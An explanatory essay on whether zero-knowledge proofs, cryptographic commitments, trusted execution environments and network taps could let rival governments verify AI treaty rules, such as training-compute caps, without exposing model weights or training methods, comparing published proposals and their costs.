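# Can cryptography and secure hardware let rival great powers verify AI agreements without revealing secrets?

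## What a verifier needs to know and what a leading AI state wants to hide

Verifying an international agreement means checking whether the parties keep its rules. Nuclear arms control has decades of practice at this, but verification for artificial intelligence is only a few years old. Compliance is also harder to observe, because an AI agreement would mostly restrict computation. To train a model, thousands of specialised chips in a data centre adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, over weeks or months. The same chips can then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. An outsider can know a data centre's location without knowing whether its chips are training a model or running one, or for whom.

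The European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US executive order set a similar threshold of 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that both relied on developers to report their own figures. Rival powers will want more than the self-reporting that governments have accepted so far. When an interviewer asked US Vice President Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, since China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes the exchange to show how contested one-sided restraint is.

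A state that restrains itself will ask for evidence that the other side is doing the same. The other side can refuse, arguing that inspection would expose its military, commercial or technical secrets. How far cryptography and secure hardware can answer this secrecy objection depends on what a verifier needs to know and how much of that is secret.

### What each rule would require

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer science. The prover is the state, together with its companies, that runs the computers and claims to comply. The verifier is the rival state or international body that checks the claim. If American inspectors examine records from a data centre in Guizhou, China is the prover. The roles swap when Chinese inspectors examine records from a data centre in Texas.

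| Possible rule | What the verifier has to establish | Secrets close to that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | How many chips the prover has, what they ran, and how many operations each job took | Size and location of computing, model design |
| Approved models only | That the weights behind each answer belong to a model on the approved list | Weights, model design |
| Banned uses | What users asked the model and what it answered | Users' data, military uses |
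| Safety tests before release | That the tested model is the deployed one, and how it scored | Weights, and the verifier's own test questions |
| Limits on AI research | What researchers are trying out, often in small experiments | Training methods |

Checking a compute cap could expose an operator's code and data, even though it seems the easiest rule to check because it comes down to counting. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second for the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. At that speed, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 116,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips for under two weeks, or some 320 chips for a year. (Real chips run below their peak, so the true figures are higher.) A verifier therefore can't identify a violation from the size of one site or the length of one job, and needs an account of what all the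 chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes such "compute accounting": the operator keeps a registry of its jobs, the verifier tests the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Testing the registry could mean re-running some of the declared jobs, which would require someone to supply their code and data.

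Verifying rules about particular models and uses requires much more information. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya, who works on verification at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, drafts a sample list of such rules for the US and China. Developers would report every model during and after training, deploy only approved models (even internally), and keep them away from banned uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya argues that total training compute, or the split between training and inference, is weak evidence of compliance with rules like these. He thinks the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose, because the weights are permitted and only the text going in and out breaks the rules. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model,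 though he asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

Cryptography and secure chips help least with verifying limits on AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No known method would reliably find every cluster of that size. Many of the 28 mechanisms the paper catalogues therefore deal with people and code, such as whistleblowers, interviews, resident auditors, and automated code review.

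Verifying compliance with any rule takes two checks, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats separately. The first is whether the declared computing was described truthfully and was permitted, and the second is whether any computing went undeclared. Assurance on the second is called completeness. A cheating prover will look for the weakest check, so a flawless proof about declared work is worth little if the forbidden run took place on chips that nobody listed.

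### The secrets at stake

A leading AI state most wants to hide its model weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released openly in 2024. One copy of its weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, small enough for a thief to carry on a single disk, and published estimates put the cost of a training run in its class at between 60 and 120 million dollars.

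Model design and training methods are even smaller. A design choice that took months of experiments to find may fit in a sentence, which an inspector could memorize. Training data is bulkier, but a competitor could also learn from it how the developer got its results. Baker and colleagues count weights and algorithms as the core property of AI laboratories because owning them brings direct economic benefits and perhaps eventually strategic ones.

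Users' data raises a different problem, because the people and firms who typed the prompts are not parties to any treaty. To check for banned uses, a verifier has to read those prompts, or at least have a machine read them.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that armies and spy agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that a treaty might have to cover even those uses in detail. It calls the resulting tension between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements.

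Baker and colleagues argue that the size and location of a state's computing are lesser secrets. A list of data centres helps a competitor much less than a set of weights does. It could help an enemy choose targets, but they point out that the same danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. The comparison is suggestive, though no AI power has yet accepted it. Some methods would also reveal only a rough location. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove theirs by how fast they respond to distant servers, without a site visit.

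The verifier may also try to steal secrets, which makes verification harder. Cankaya assumes the worst case on both sides, with a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and assumes that a hostile verifier wants to steal weights, code and training data. Any device the verifier installs in the prover's building might give it access to them. If the parties cannot find monitoring that both trust, the remaining options are crude. *The Closing Window* (2026) names two. States could open all their workloads to view, or they could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also mean losing the income from running existing models.

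### The basic tools

The proposals for avoiding that choice draw on a small set of tools. The simplest is the cryptographic commitment. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the file produces a different fingerprint. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its training data in January. When the verifier asks in June to have the data checked, the developer must produce the very file it had in January, because nobody knows how to construct another with the same hash. Until then the verifier has seen only a string of characters. (If the file is short enough to guess, the developer mixes in random digits first, so that nobody can find it by trial.)

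A Merkle tree extends this to large collections. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. With about a million documents, the tree has twenty levels, so the developer can show that one document belonged to the collection by revealing it and twenty hashes. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and check it against the published one, without seeing any other document. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that developers publish such a commitment before training starts, covering the model's design, dataset and starting weights.

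A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true, without showing the data to anyone or revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier puts the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again, and the prover says whether she swapped them. A prover who could see no difference would guess right half the time, so the chance of twenty correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the verifier can be confident that the colours differ, though she still doesn't know which ball is which colour. For AI, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model with hidden, committed weights reaches a claimed score on texts that the auditor can see. However, the proof doesn't hide anything included in the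 statement itself. In that scheme the public statement includes the model's architecture, so a developer who wants to keep the model's design secret would have to reveal part of it.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, uses part of a chip to isolate a computation and encrypt its memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what happens inside. For example, a prover may have secret model weights and a verifier may have secret test questions, which must stay hidden because a prover who saw them could prepare the model to pass. Both send their material, encrypted, to a program that both have read beforehand. The program runs the test inside the TEE and outputs only the score. Commercial chips already offer versions of this approach, called confidential computing, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), using it on AI chips for governance still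 requires research and development.

The verifier also has to know that the agreed program is the one running, and remote attestation provides evidence of this. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and a hash of the code it loaded. The prover cannot replay an old report because it would contain the wrong number. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the signature traces back to a root of trust that belongs to the chip's manufacturer. A verifier who distrusts the manufacturer therefore has little reason to believe the report.

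### How many checks are enough

No verifier could examine every job in a large data centre. Most proposals have the prover commit to everything and the verifier open a random few. If a share p of the records is false, one random check misses the falsehoods with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

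If a prover falsifies 1% of its records, a verifier who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, because 0.99^300 is about 0.049. For 95% confidence, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the fraction falsified, so catching a prover who falsifies only 0.1% takes about 3,000. Cankaya and colleagues give a similar example, in which 3,200 checks detect 0.1% falsification with 96% probability.

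The formula does not depend on the total number of records. Each draw hits a false record with probability p, so 3,000 draws work as well for ten billion records as for ten million. The verifier must choose records at random, and only after the prover has committed to them, since otherwise the prover would correct the ones it expected to show. The formula also assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false.

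This result holds when the violation is a fixed share of the whole. A cap of 10^25 operations is an absolute amount, so a run of that size is a smaller share of the total when the prover owns more chips, and inspectors have to sample more of them. Shavit calculated how many chips they would have to sample each year to have a 90% chance of catching a run just under 10^25 operations: 7 if the prover owns a thousand H100s, 771 if it owns a hundred thousand, and about 77,000 if it owns ten million. He still thought the job manageable. For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated 232,000 samples a year and about 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

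Sampling deters cheating because a single failed check can expose a state that wants to look compliant. Cankaya bases his design on this, but notes that a flipped bit or faulty software can also cause a mismatch. If honest equipment spoiled one record in a thousand, 3,000 checks would turn up about three mismatches in a data centre where nobody had cheated. The parties would need an agreed procedure for telling error from fraud, and each step of such an investigation may require more disclosure.

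### Where the proposals came from

Computer scientists were already studying how a developer could use records of a training run to prove that it had carried out the run, a problem Jia and colleagues named "proof-of-learning" in 2021. Shavit, then at Harvard, adapted that work to check whether companies and rival governments follow agreed rules on training. In his 2023 design, the chip's built-in software copies the piece of the model in its memory at random moments and stores a hash of it. The party being checked, called the prover, keeps a transcript of the run that includes its data, settings and intermediate weights. The verifier later picks chips at random, reads the hashes and asks for the transcripts that lead to them. The two parties then test together whether the recorded steps produce the hashed weights, without the verifier seeing the contents. Tracking chip sales is meant to ensure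 that no chips are left out of the sampling. Shavit required that models, data and settings be protected, but he presented the design as a set of open problems rather than a finished system. He considered cryptographic proofs too slow for the largest runs.

Later overviews took hostile governments as the standard case and made confidentiality central to their designs. Scher and Thiergart proposed TEEs that would run only code approved by both sides. They conceded that the vast majority of their methods needed years of development, and suggested that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology, but such access is what states worried about secrecy object to. Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, required that even declarations of computing use stay confidential. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on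 data-centre computing in 2025 but could do so after about five years of serious effort. These are forecasts, and most of the equipment they depend on had not yet been built or tested against attack.

### When the objection would fall away

Cryptography and secure hardware overcome the secrecy objection only if the verifier gets enough assurance, the prover reveals nothing it wants to keep secret, and both sides believe that these two conditions are met.

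Adequate assurance does not require certainty. Cankaya asks that evasion be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter, and Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might accept. What counts as exposure depends on the prover. A state may be willing to publish the addresses of its data centres but not to reveal anything about how it trains its models, in which case it could accept a method that leaks only addresses.

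The equipment must be secure, and each government must also be convinced that it is, because neither can take the other's engineers at their word. A chip with no hidden back doors could still fail as a verification tool if the verifier's intelligence service cannot confirm that it has none. The prover's intelligence service must likewise be convinced that every cable and sensor the verifier brings into the building is safe.

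## The case for zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs appeal to people designing verification because a suspicious government can check one on its own, with a public program and a laptop, without seeing the prover's weights, data or code. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this approach, expect the proof to be a file of about 200 kilobytes that a verifier could check in milliseconds.

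Researchers originally intended zero-knowledge proofs of training for companies. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) linked them to laws like the EU AI Act, which require firms to assess and manage the risks of their systems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues extend the idea to treaties between rivals. They argue that trust between states can't rest on any single firm's supply chain, since a handful of companies own the designs of AI chips. They estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years to design, certify and install, while a deployable prototype of the proofs could be ready in about three.

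Baker and colleagues agreed with Shavit that zero-knowledge proofs of training were promising but impractical for the largest training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree about the systems that existed, but they blame how those systems built their proofs and think a different construction would avoid most of the overhead.

### What earlier systems achieved

To prove a calculation in zero knowledge, the prover rewrites it as a long list of equations, called constraints, that all hold only if every intermediate result is right. The prover then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why this is so slow for neural networks. AI chips are good at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use whole numbers about 256 bits long. The intermediate results also need far more memory than the model.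 Proving one small training step for a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

Most early systems covered inference. ZKML, published in 2024, took about an hour to prove an output of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model. In the same year, zkLLM handled a model with 13 billion parameters. On a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, it took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, a single run of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through the model.

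At that speed, random checks are affordable. If each of the 300 checks in the earlier sampling example is one zkLLM proof, they would take 300 × 803 seconds, or about 67 GPU-hours, and cost less than $150 at $2 per GPU-hour. But proving the entire training run of a 13-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take one A100 about 12,000 years, even counting only the forward passes.

Xia and colleagues tested the public versions of several systems. With zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 47.8 seconds to prove, or about 25 minutes for all 32 layers. That is nearly twice the published time for a model almost twice as large, although they used revised code and a somewhat different GPU. Proving a layer took 249 to 341 times as long as computing it. The revised code also accepted a proof after someone had changed the model's weights, because it did not tie the weight values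 to the claim. The mathematics behind zkLLM allows for this tie, so the fault lies in the program, which is what a treaty verifier would rely on.

Proofs of inference have since become faster. DeepProve, a 2026 system, proves whole generated texts at 86 to 174 tokens a minute, though only for small models. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, but Xia and colleagues warn that this figure comes from a blog post without peer review. If it is accurate, the time per token has fallen about twentyfold since zkLLM, with a newer chip and a larger model.

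Training is harder to prove because each step also includes a backward pass (backpropagation), which calculates how every weight should change, and an update to the weights. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) followed with Kaizen, which proves training one round at a time without fixing the number of rounds in advance. According to *zkLLMPoT*, Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each round for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network.

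VeriLoRA, published in 2026, handled models of up to 13 billion parameters, but for a kind of training that takes less computation. It proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, in which the developer freezes the model and trains a small add-on. Proving one step took about 250 seconds in the published tests and 327 seconds in tests by Xia and colleagues. Xia and colleagues also found that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as performing it.

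Even a fast proof of this kind might not satisfy a secretive state. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, because the public checking algorithm contains it. The verifier would learn how its rival trains models, though nothing about the data or the weights.

Some researchers now prove something about the finished model instead of the training process. *zkLLMPoT* does this because a proof of every training step grows with the length of the run, while a proof about the final weights does not. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations of one such audit took 131 seconds. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close the model is to the best achievable result. Proofs like these could support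 a rule about which capabilities a model is allowed to have, but they can't enforce a cap on training compute, because the final weights don't show how much compute was used.

### A training run under the protocol

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still want to verify the training process, but they prove only a small, random part of it. Their worked example is a run the size of the one that produced Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 126 layers.

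Before training starts, the prover writes a specification of one complete training step in a format that a program can read. It lists each layer's operations and their sizes, the number formats, the order of additions, the way chips exchange results, and the random seeds that decide which data comes when. The prover then publishes one hash:

h = H( H(specification) ‖ R(data) ‖ R(w₀) )

Here H is a hash function, R is the root of a Merkle tree, w₀ stands for the starting weights, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end.

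So far the prover has only made a promise, so the next step ties that promise to real machines. The verifier picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the prover runs one full training step on them, starting from w₀. The prover then proves that the documents belong to the dataset and that the step followed the specification. It can't prepare this step in advance because it doesn't know which documents the verifier will choose.

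During training, the chips hash six arrays of intermediate results in each layer: the layer's input, its output, and four arrays from the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to each other. For a model with 126 layers, this produces 756 hashes per step. Each step's hashes feed into the next entry in the record, so changing step 400 afterwards would alter every entry that follows.

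The prover makes all of these hashes itself, so it could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. The protocol therefore adds hashes from a device on the cables between servers, which records the traffic independently of the prover.

The verifier chooses a secret random seed before the run and publishes a commitment to it. Once the record is frozen, the verifier reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The early commitment keeps the verifier from changing its choice after seeing the record. The prover re-runs the selected parts and proves that they match the hashes. If the prover can't produce the data for a selected step, it fails the check, and the verifier doesn't draw a replacement step.

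Storage limits how far back such a challenge can reach. The paper's storage budget covers the weights of the last 100 steps, about 81 terabytes. Keeping the weights for all 100,000 steps of the example run would take 81 petabytes. Without that storage, the prover would have to rebuild old steps exactly from occasional saved copies, or the verifier would have to finish checking each stretch of the run before the prover deletes its weights.

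### Checking results without repeating them

The proof takes less computation because it leaves out the training itself. When the verifier challenges a step, the prover's chips rerun it normally, at full speed, and output the intermediate results. A public program then checks that these results match the hashes from the original run and that a sample of them were computed correctly from their inputs. This program runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves it has run a program correctly.

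One matrix multiplication in a layer of the example model produces 2,048 × 16,384 numbers, about 33.5 million, each of which is a sum of 16,384 products. Proving all of them would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints. The protocol instead recomputes only 4,605 of them, which takes about 7 × 10^9 constraints. If 1% of the results were false, the chance that all 4,605 checks would miss them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20.

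That tiny probability applies to one array in one step, and the assurance for a whole run is weaker. If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier samples 1,000 of them, it has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing every false one. With the same sample, a single false step among 100,000 would go undetected 99% of the time. The paper acknowledges this and claims only to detect large-scale cheating. That may be enough for a compute cap, since a prover has to falsify a great deal to hide a large amount of computing.

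This construction also limits what the verifier learns about training methods. The checking program is the same for every model and reads the specification as a private input, much as a spreadsheet program can open any company's accounts. The verifier can inspect the program but sees only a hash of the specification. The authors think the verifier could infer little more than the number of layers and the model's rough size. If they are right, this removes one of critics' two main complaints, the other being cost.

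### Rounding and repeatability

Earlier systems proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. They usually multiply in a 16-bit format called BF16 and keep running totals in a 32-bit format called FP32. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

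Proof systems need exact arithmetic, in which order makes no difference, so their designers first converted the model to whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the verifier wants to know that particular chips performed a particular sequence of operations. Their protocol proves the rounded arithmetic directly. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then uses exact equations to show that the chip multiplied, added and rounded according to the standard rules. They estimate that one multiplication followed by one addition takes about 90 constraints, with a possible range of 50 to 150. For more complicated functions of a single BF16 number, the program looks up the result in a table, since a 16-bit format has only 65,536 possible values.

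This fidelity rules out a well-known shortcut, Freivalds' test, which checks whether C is the product of two matrices A and B by choosing a random list of numbers r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. The test is far quicker than recomputing C when the numbers are exact. But rounding makes the two calculations, which add numbers in different orders, give slightly different results even when the chip made no mistake, so the test would reject honest provers. The protocol has to sample individual results instead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a version of the test that tolerates rounding could cut the main part of the proving work by a factor of 10 to 100, but nobody has found one for this purpose.

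The prover must also be able to repeat a step and get identical results down to the last bit. Ordinary training doesn't work like that, because thousands of parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order and the chips add up the results as they arrive. In a test on eight H100s training a 7-billion-parameter model, forcing a fixed order slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192.

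Their test spread the model across chips in a way that suits fixed ordering. The largest runs usually also split single matrix multiplications between the chips of one server, and the available fixed-order settings cut communication speed by 64 to 89% in that arrangement. They believe custom software could avoid the loss, but they haven't built it.

Hardware faults would still occasionally break exact repetition. Large operators see roughly one silent error, in which a chip gives a wrong result without warning, every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of ten million GPU-hours would therefore contain about 100 to 1,000 such errors. A careful cheater could try to disguise deliberate changes as these faults, and no established statistical test distinguishes the two.

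### Enforcing a compute cap

A cap on training compute is the first rule that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to enforce. The prover commits to a maximum before the run, and each proof of a step carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ cap

F(t) is the total number of operations through step t, and f(t) is the number the specification requires for step t. If each step takes 10^20 operations and the cap is 10^25, the total reaches the cap after 100,000 steps, and the prover can't produce a valid proof for the next step. Updating the total takes almost no extra computation.

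The total is calculated from the declared design, since no meter on the chip measures it. A dishonest prover could therefore declare a smaller job than the one it runs, by understating the size of the model, the amount of data or the number of steps. An oversized model would have weights that don't fit the committed Merkle tree, or more layers than the recorded chain allows. Extra steps would produce more network traffic than the record accounts for. To catch extra data, the verifier checks whether the inputs of randomly chosen steps belong to the committed dataset. If the prover trains on α times the declared data, Q such checks catch it with probability

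P = 1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks can detect a doubling of the training data with 99% probability, while detecting a 10% increase with the same probability takes 49. This whole set of checks would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run.

They analyse only provers who declare too little computation, but a state might also have reason to declare too much. Xia and colleagues cite an attack on proofs of inference in which the provider keeps a model's official size but chooses weights that reduce it to a trivial calculation, and the proof still passes. If a state could do something similar in training, it could report that thousands of chips were training a permitted model while some of them were training a forbidden one.

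### The dispute over cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs have an overhead of about 500,000 times the computation used in training. Their own estimate of the overhead on the training side is 2 to 10%. The two estimates measure different work. The higher one is for systems that prove the calculation itself. The lower one covers what the prover must do during the run so that parts of it can be checked later: fixing the order of operations (1.6 to 8.2%), hashing intermediate results (0.5 to 1.5%) and storing weights (under 0.1%).

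The proofs come on top, and their cost depends on how many the verifier demands. The authors price four kinds of check and suggest a mix for a run of 100,000 steps:

| Check | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of each | Number in the suggested mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as a matrix multiplication | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| Forward or backward pass through one layer | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
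| Forward or backward pass through six layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A whole step, both directions, all 126 layers | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The mix costs about 326,000 dollars, a third of a percent of the training budget, but gives weaker assurance than the protocol could. If 1% of the steps were false, ten whole-step checks would hit a false one only about 10% of the time. The 10,000 smaller checks improve on this, by an amount that depends on how much of each false step is wrong. Checking 1,000 whole steps would cost 14 million dollars, 14% of the budget, and checking all 100,000 would cost fourteen times as much as the training.

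Even those whole-step checks depend on sampling. The paper assumes that one GPU can prove about a million constraints a second, or about 11,000 multiply-adds at 90 constraints each. An H100 running at 10^15 operations a second performs about 5 × 10^14 multiply-adds in that time. Proving all of the arithmetic this way would therefore be tens of billions of times slower than doing it, far worse than the critics' figure. The low estimate is possible only because the verifier leaves almost everything unproved and relies on the chance of detection to deter cheating.

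That can be a reasonable trade-off, since arms inspectors also work with samples. But nobody has measured the 2 to 10% overhead on a working end-to-end system. The slowdown from fixed ordering comes from tests on a model with less than a fiftieth of the example's parameters, and it grew with text length. The estimate for hashing assumes an optimised program that does not exist yet, and the existing method has an overhead of 1.6 to 3.3%. The seven-hour figure assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, whereas a step in a frontier run processes millions. Each number in a weight update is a sum over all of those tokens, so fully proving a real step would probably take much longer.

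Xia and colleagues mention a related system that has been measured. It commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later recomputes a sample of them in trusted hardware rather than in a proof. The system slowed training by 11 to 36%. The designs differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that recording a run for later checking can slow it by more than a few percent.

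### The claim about backpropagation

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with a million parameters or more. They call this the riskiest of their open problems, because a fundamental obstacle to such a proof would force them to redesign the protocol.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Kaizen proved rounds of training on VGG-11, a network with millions of parameters. The same paper by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues credits *zkDL* with proofs for networks with tens of millions of parameters, and it says VeriLoRA proves the backward pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, although only the small add-on changes. Their detailed description of the problem states the claim more carefully, saying that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips really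 use, and none of these earlier systems contradicts that.

The correction somewhat strengthens the case. At least three systems have proved backward passes, so backpropagation itself is unlikely to be the obstacle. No one has yet tested a proof that combines a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), real rounding and results that match the chip's to the last bit. The target for a first demonstration is a transformer with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than the model in the cost estimates.

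### What the design leaves out

The protocol covers only dense pre-training. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, and a dense model uses all of its weights for every token. Many leading models instead use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through a small part of the network. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion of them at a time. The specification can't fix in advance which parts a token will use, so the prover would also have to commit to those choices during the run.

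The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its own answers. The training data in that phase doesn't exist until the model produces it, so the prover can't commit to it beforehand. The paper suggests starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can decide whether an answer is correct. It says both cases could be added without changing the basic design. Until they are added, though, a state could comply with a verified cap on pre-training and put its additional computing into reinforcement learning.

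Training runs spread over several data centres are another gap, and the full list has thirteen open problems. The timetable depends on three of them: faster fixed-order software for the attention mechanism, a reliable way to match network traffic with the arrays inside the model, and the proof of backpropagation. The June 2026 estimate of about 36 months would put a proof of concept in mid-2029, but it depends on coordinated progress by cryptographers, chip specialists and AI engineers.

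Other designers have not waited for zero-knowledge proofs to mature. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Shavit proposed running the checks on a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust. Cankaya prefers to examine sampled records on isolated computers and calls zero-knowledge proofs his "tentative plan B", to be adopted if they mature. His design already uses network taps and random sampling from committed records, so proofs could later replace the isolated computers without changing the rest of the design.

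### The need for a witness on the network

A mathematical proof that a set of numbers is consistent doesn't show that a particular building full of chips produced them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves a similar limit for claims whose truth depends on answers from an outside source, such as a laboratory test of a secret molecule. In general, no proof can establish such a claim while keeping the secret hidden, even if both sides have plenty of time. Such a proof becomes possible if the source signs its answers, because the prover can then show that it holds validly signed results without revealing them. Everyone must still trust the signer to report only genuine answers.

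Their theorem is about idealised sources, not data centres. Still, the tap in the training protocol has a role much like the signer's, since it supplies evidence about the physical world that the prover could not have made up alone. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues openly describe the tap as essential to the trust the whole system can offer.

The proposal includes two ways to monitor network traffic. The stronger is a separate device that belongs to the verifier and passively copies the traffic. The weaker is a programmable network card in the prover's own servers, which signs its reports with a key that depends on the card's manufacturer. The card would be easier to install, but it brings back the reliance on a chip company that the proofs were supposed to remove. The proposal therefore calls for the separate device in any agreement that has to withstand a well-resourced state. It lists as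 an open problem how to build an openly designed and formally verified version that can hash traffic at 400 gigabits a second. Both options would miss the traffic between chips inside the same server.

The tap also needs a secret key for its hashes. Without one, a verifier who could guess the traffic might test those guesses against the hashes. The protocol therefore gives the key to the prover and the tap but not to the verifier, and the security analysis assumes that the prover and the tap don't collude. The verifier would have to accept that assumption even though the tap sits in its rival's building.

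## The case for confidential computing and attested logs

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are already on sale, whereas Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to have a prototype of their training proofs around mid-2029. Intel, AMD and Nvidia build TEEs into server chips, and companies such as Google and Microsoft rent out machines that have them. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that treaty verifiers could build on this equipment instead of starting from scratch.

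The argument begins with commercial demand. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, a smaller company, have designed AI services in which the user's app checks a TEE's attestation before sending a prompt. These companies want to prove that they can't read their users' data, rather than just promise not to. An auditor would check a data centre in much the same way, so AI companies already have a financial reason to solve many of the problems a verifier would face.

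The same mechanism could serve both privacy and audit. A TEE stops the operator from reading prompts, and attestation shows whether the operator has replaced the program that handles them. If that program has to pass each request through a safety filter and record each job, an auditor can confirm that it does so without reading anyone's chats. Gloria Z wrote partly to answer people who regard lost privacy as a "freedom tax" that the public must accept in exchange for safe AI.

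Commercial supply of confidential computing for AI is patchy. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google rents out confidential machines but doesn't offer TEE-protected inference through its API for Gemini models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both working on confidential AI. *Beyond Training* still expects that companies could run inference in TEEs within two to three years if a regulator required it.

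### How a chip attests to its software

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor manages their memory and can read it, and so can whoever controls the server. Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single application that had to be specially written and could use little memory. Newer Intel and AMD chips protect a whole virtual machine, which can run ordinary software.

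The processor creates a new encryption key each time a confidential virtual machine starts and destroys the key when the machine stops. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. The hypervisor can still track which parts of memory the program uses and when.

Encryption would protect a dishonest program as well as an honest one, so the verifier also needs to know what is running. A computer starts in stages, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and a protected register combines the results:

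m(k) = H( m(k − 1) ‖ H(component k) )

Here m(k) is the register's value after k components have loaded, and H and ‖ again stand for hashing and joining. If someone alters the operating system, its hash changes, and so does every later value of the register. The final value, called the measurement, identifies all the measured software and the order in which it loaded.

In remote attestation, the chip signs a report that contains the measurement and its firmware versions. It signs with a private key derived from secret numbers that the maker burned into it during manufacture. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The verifier follows the certificates up to the maker's root certificate, then compares the measurement in the report with the one it expects.

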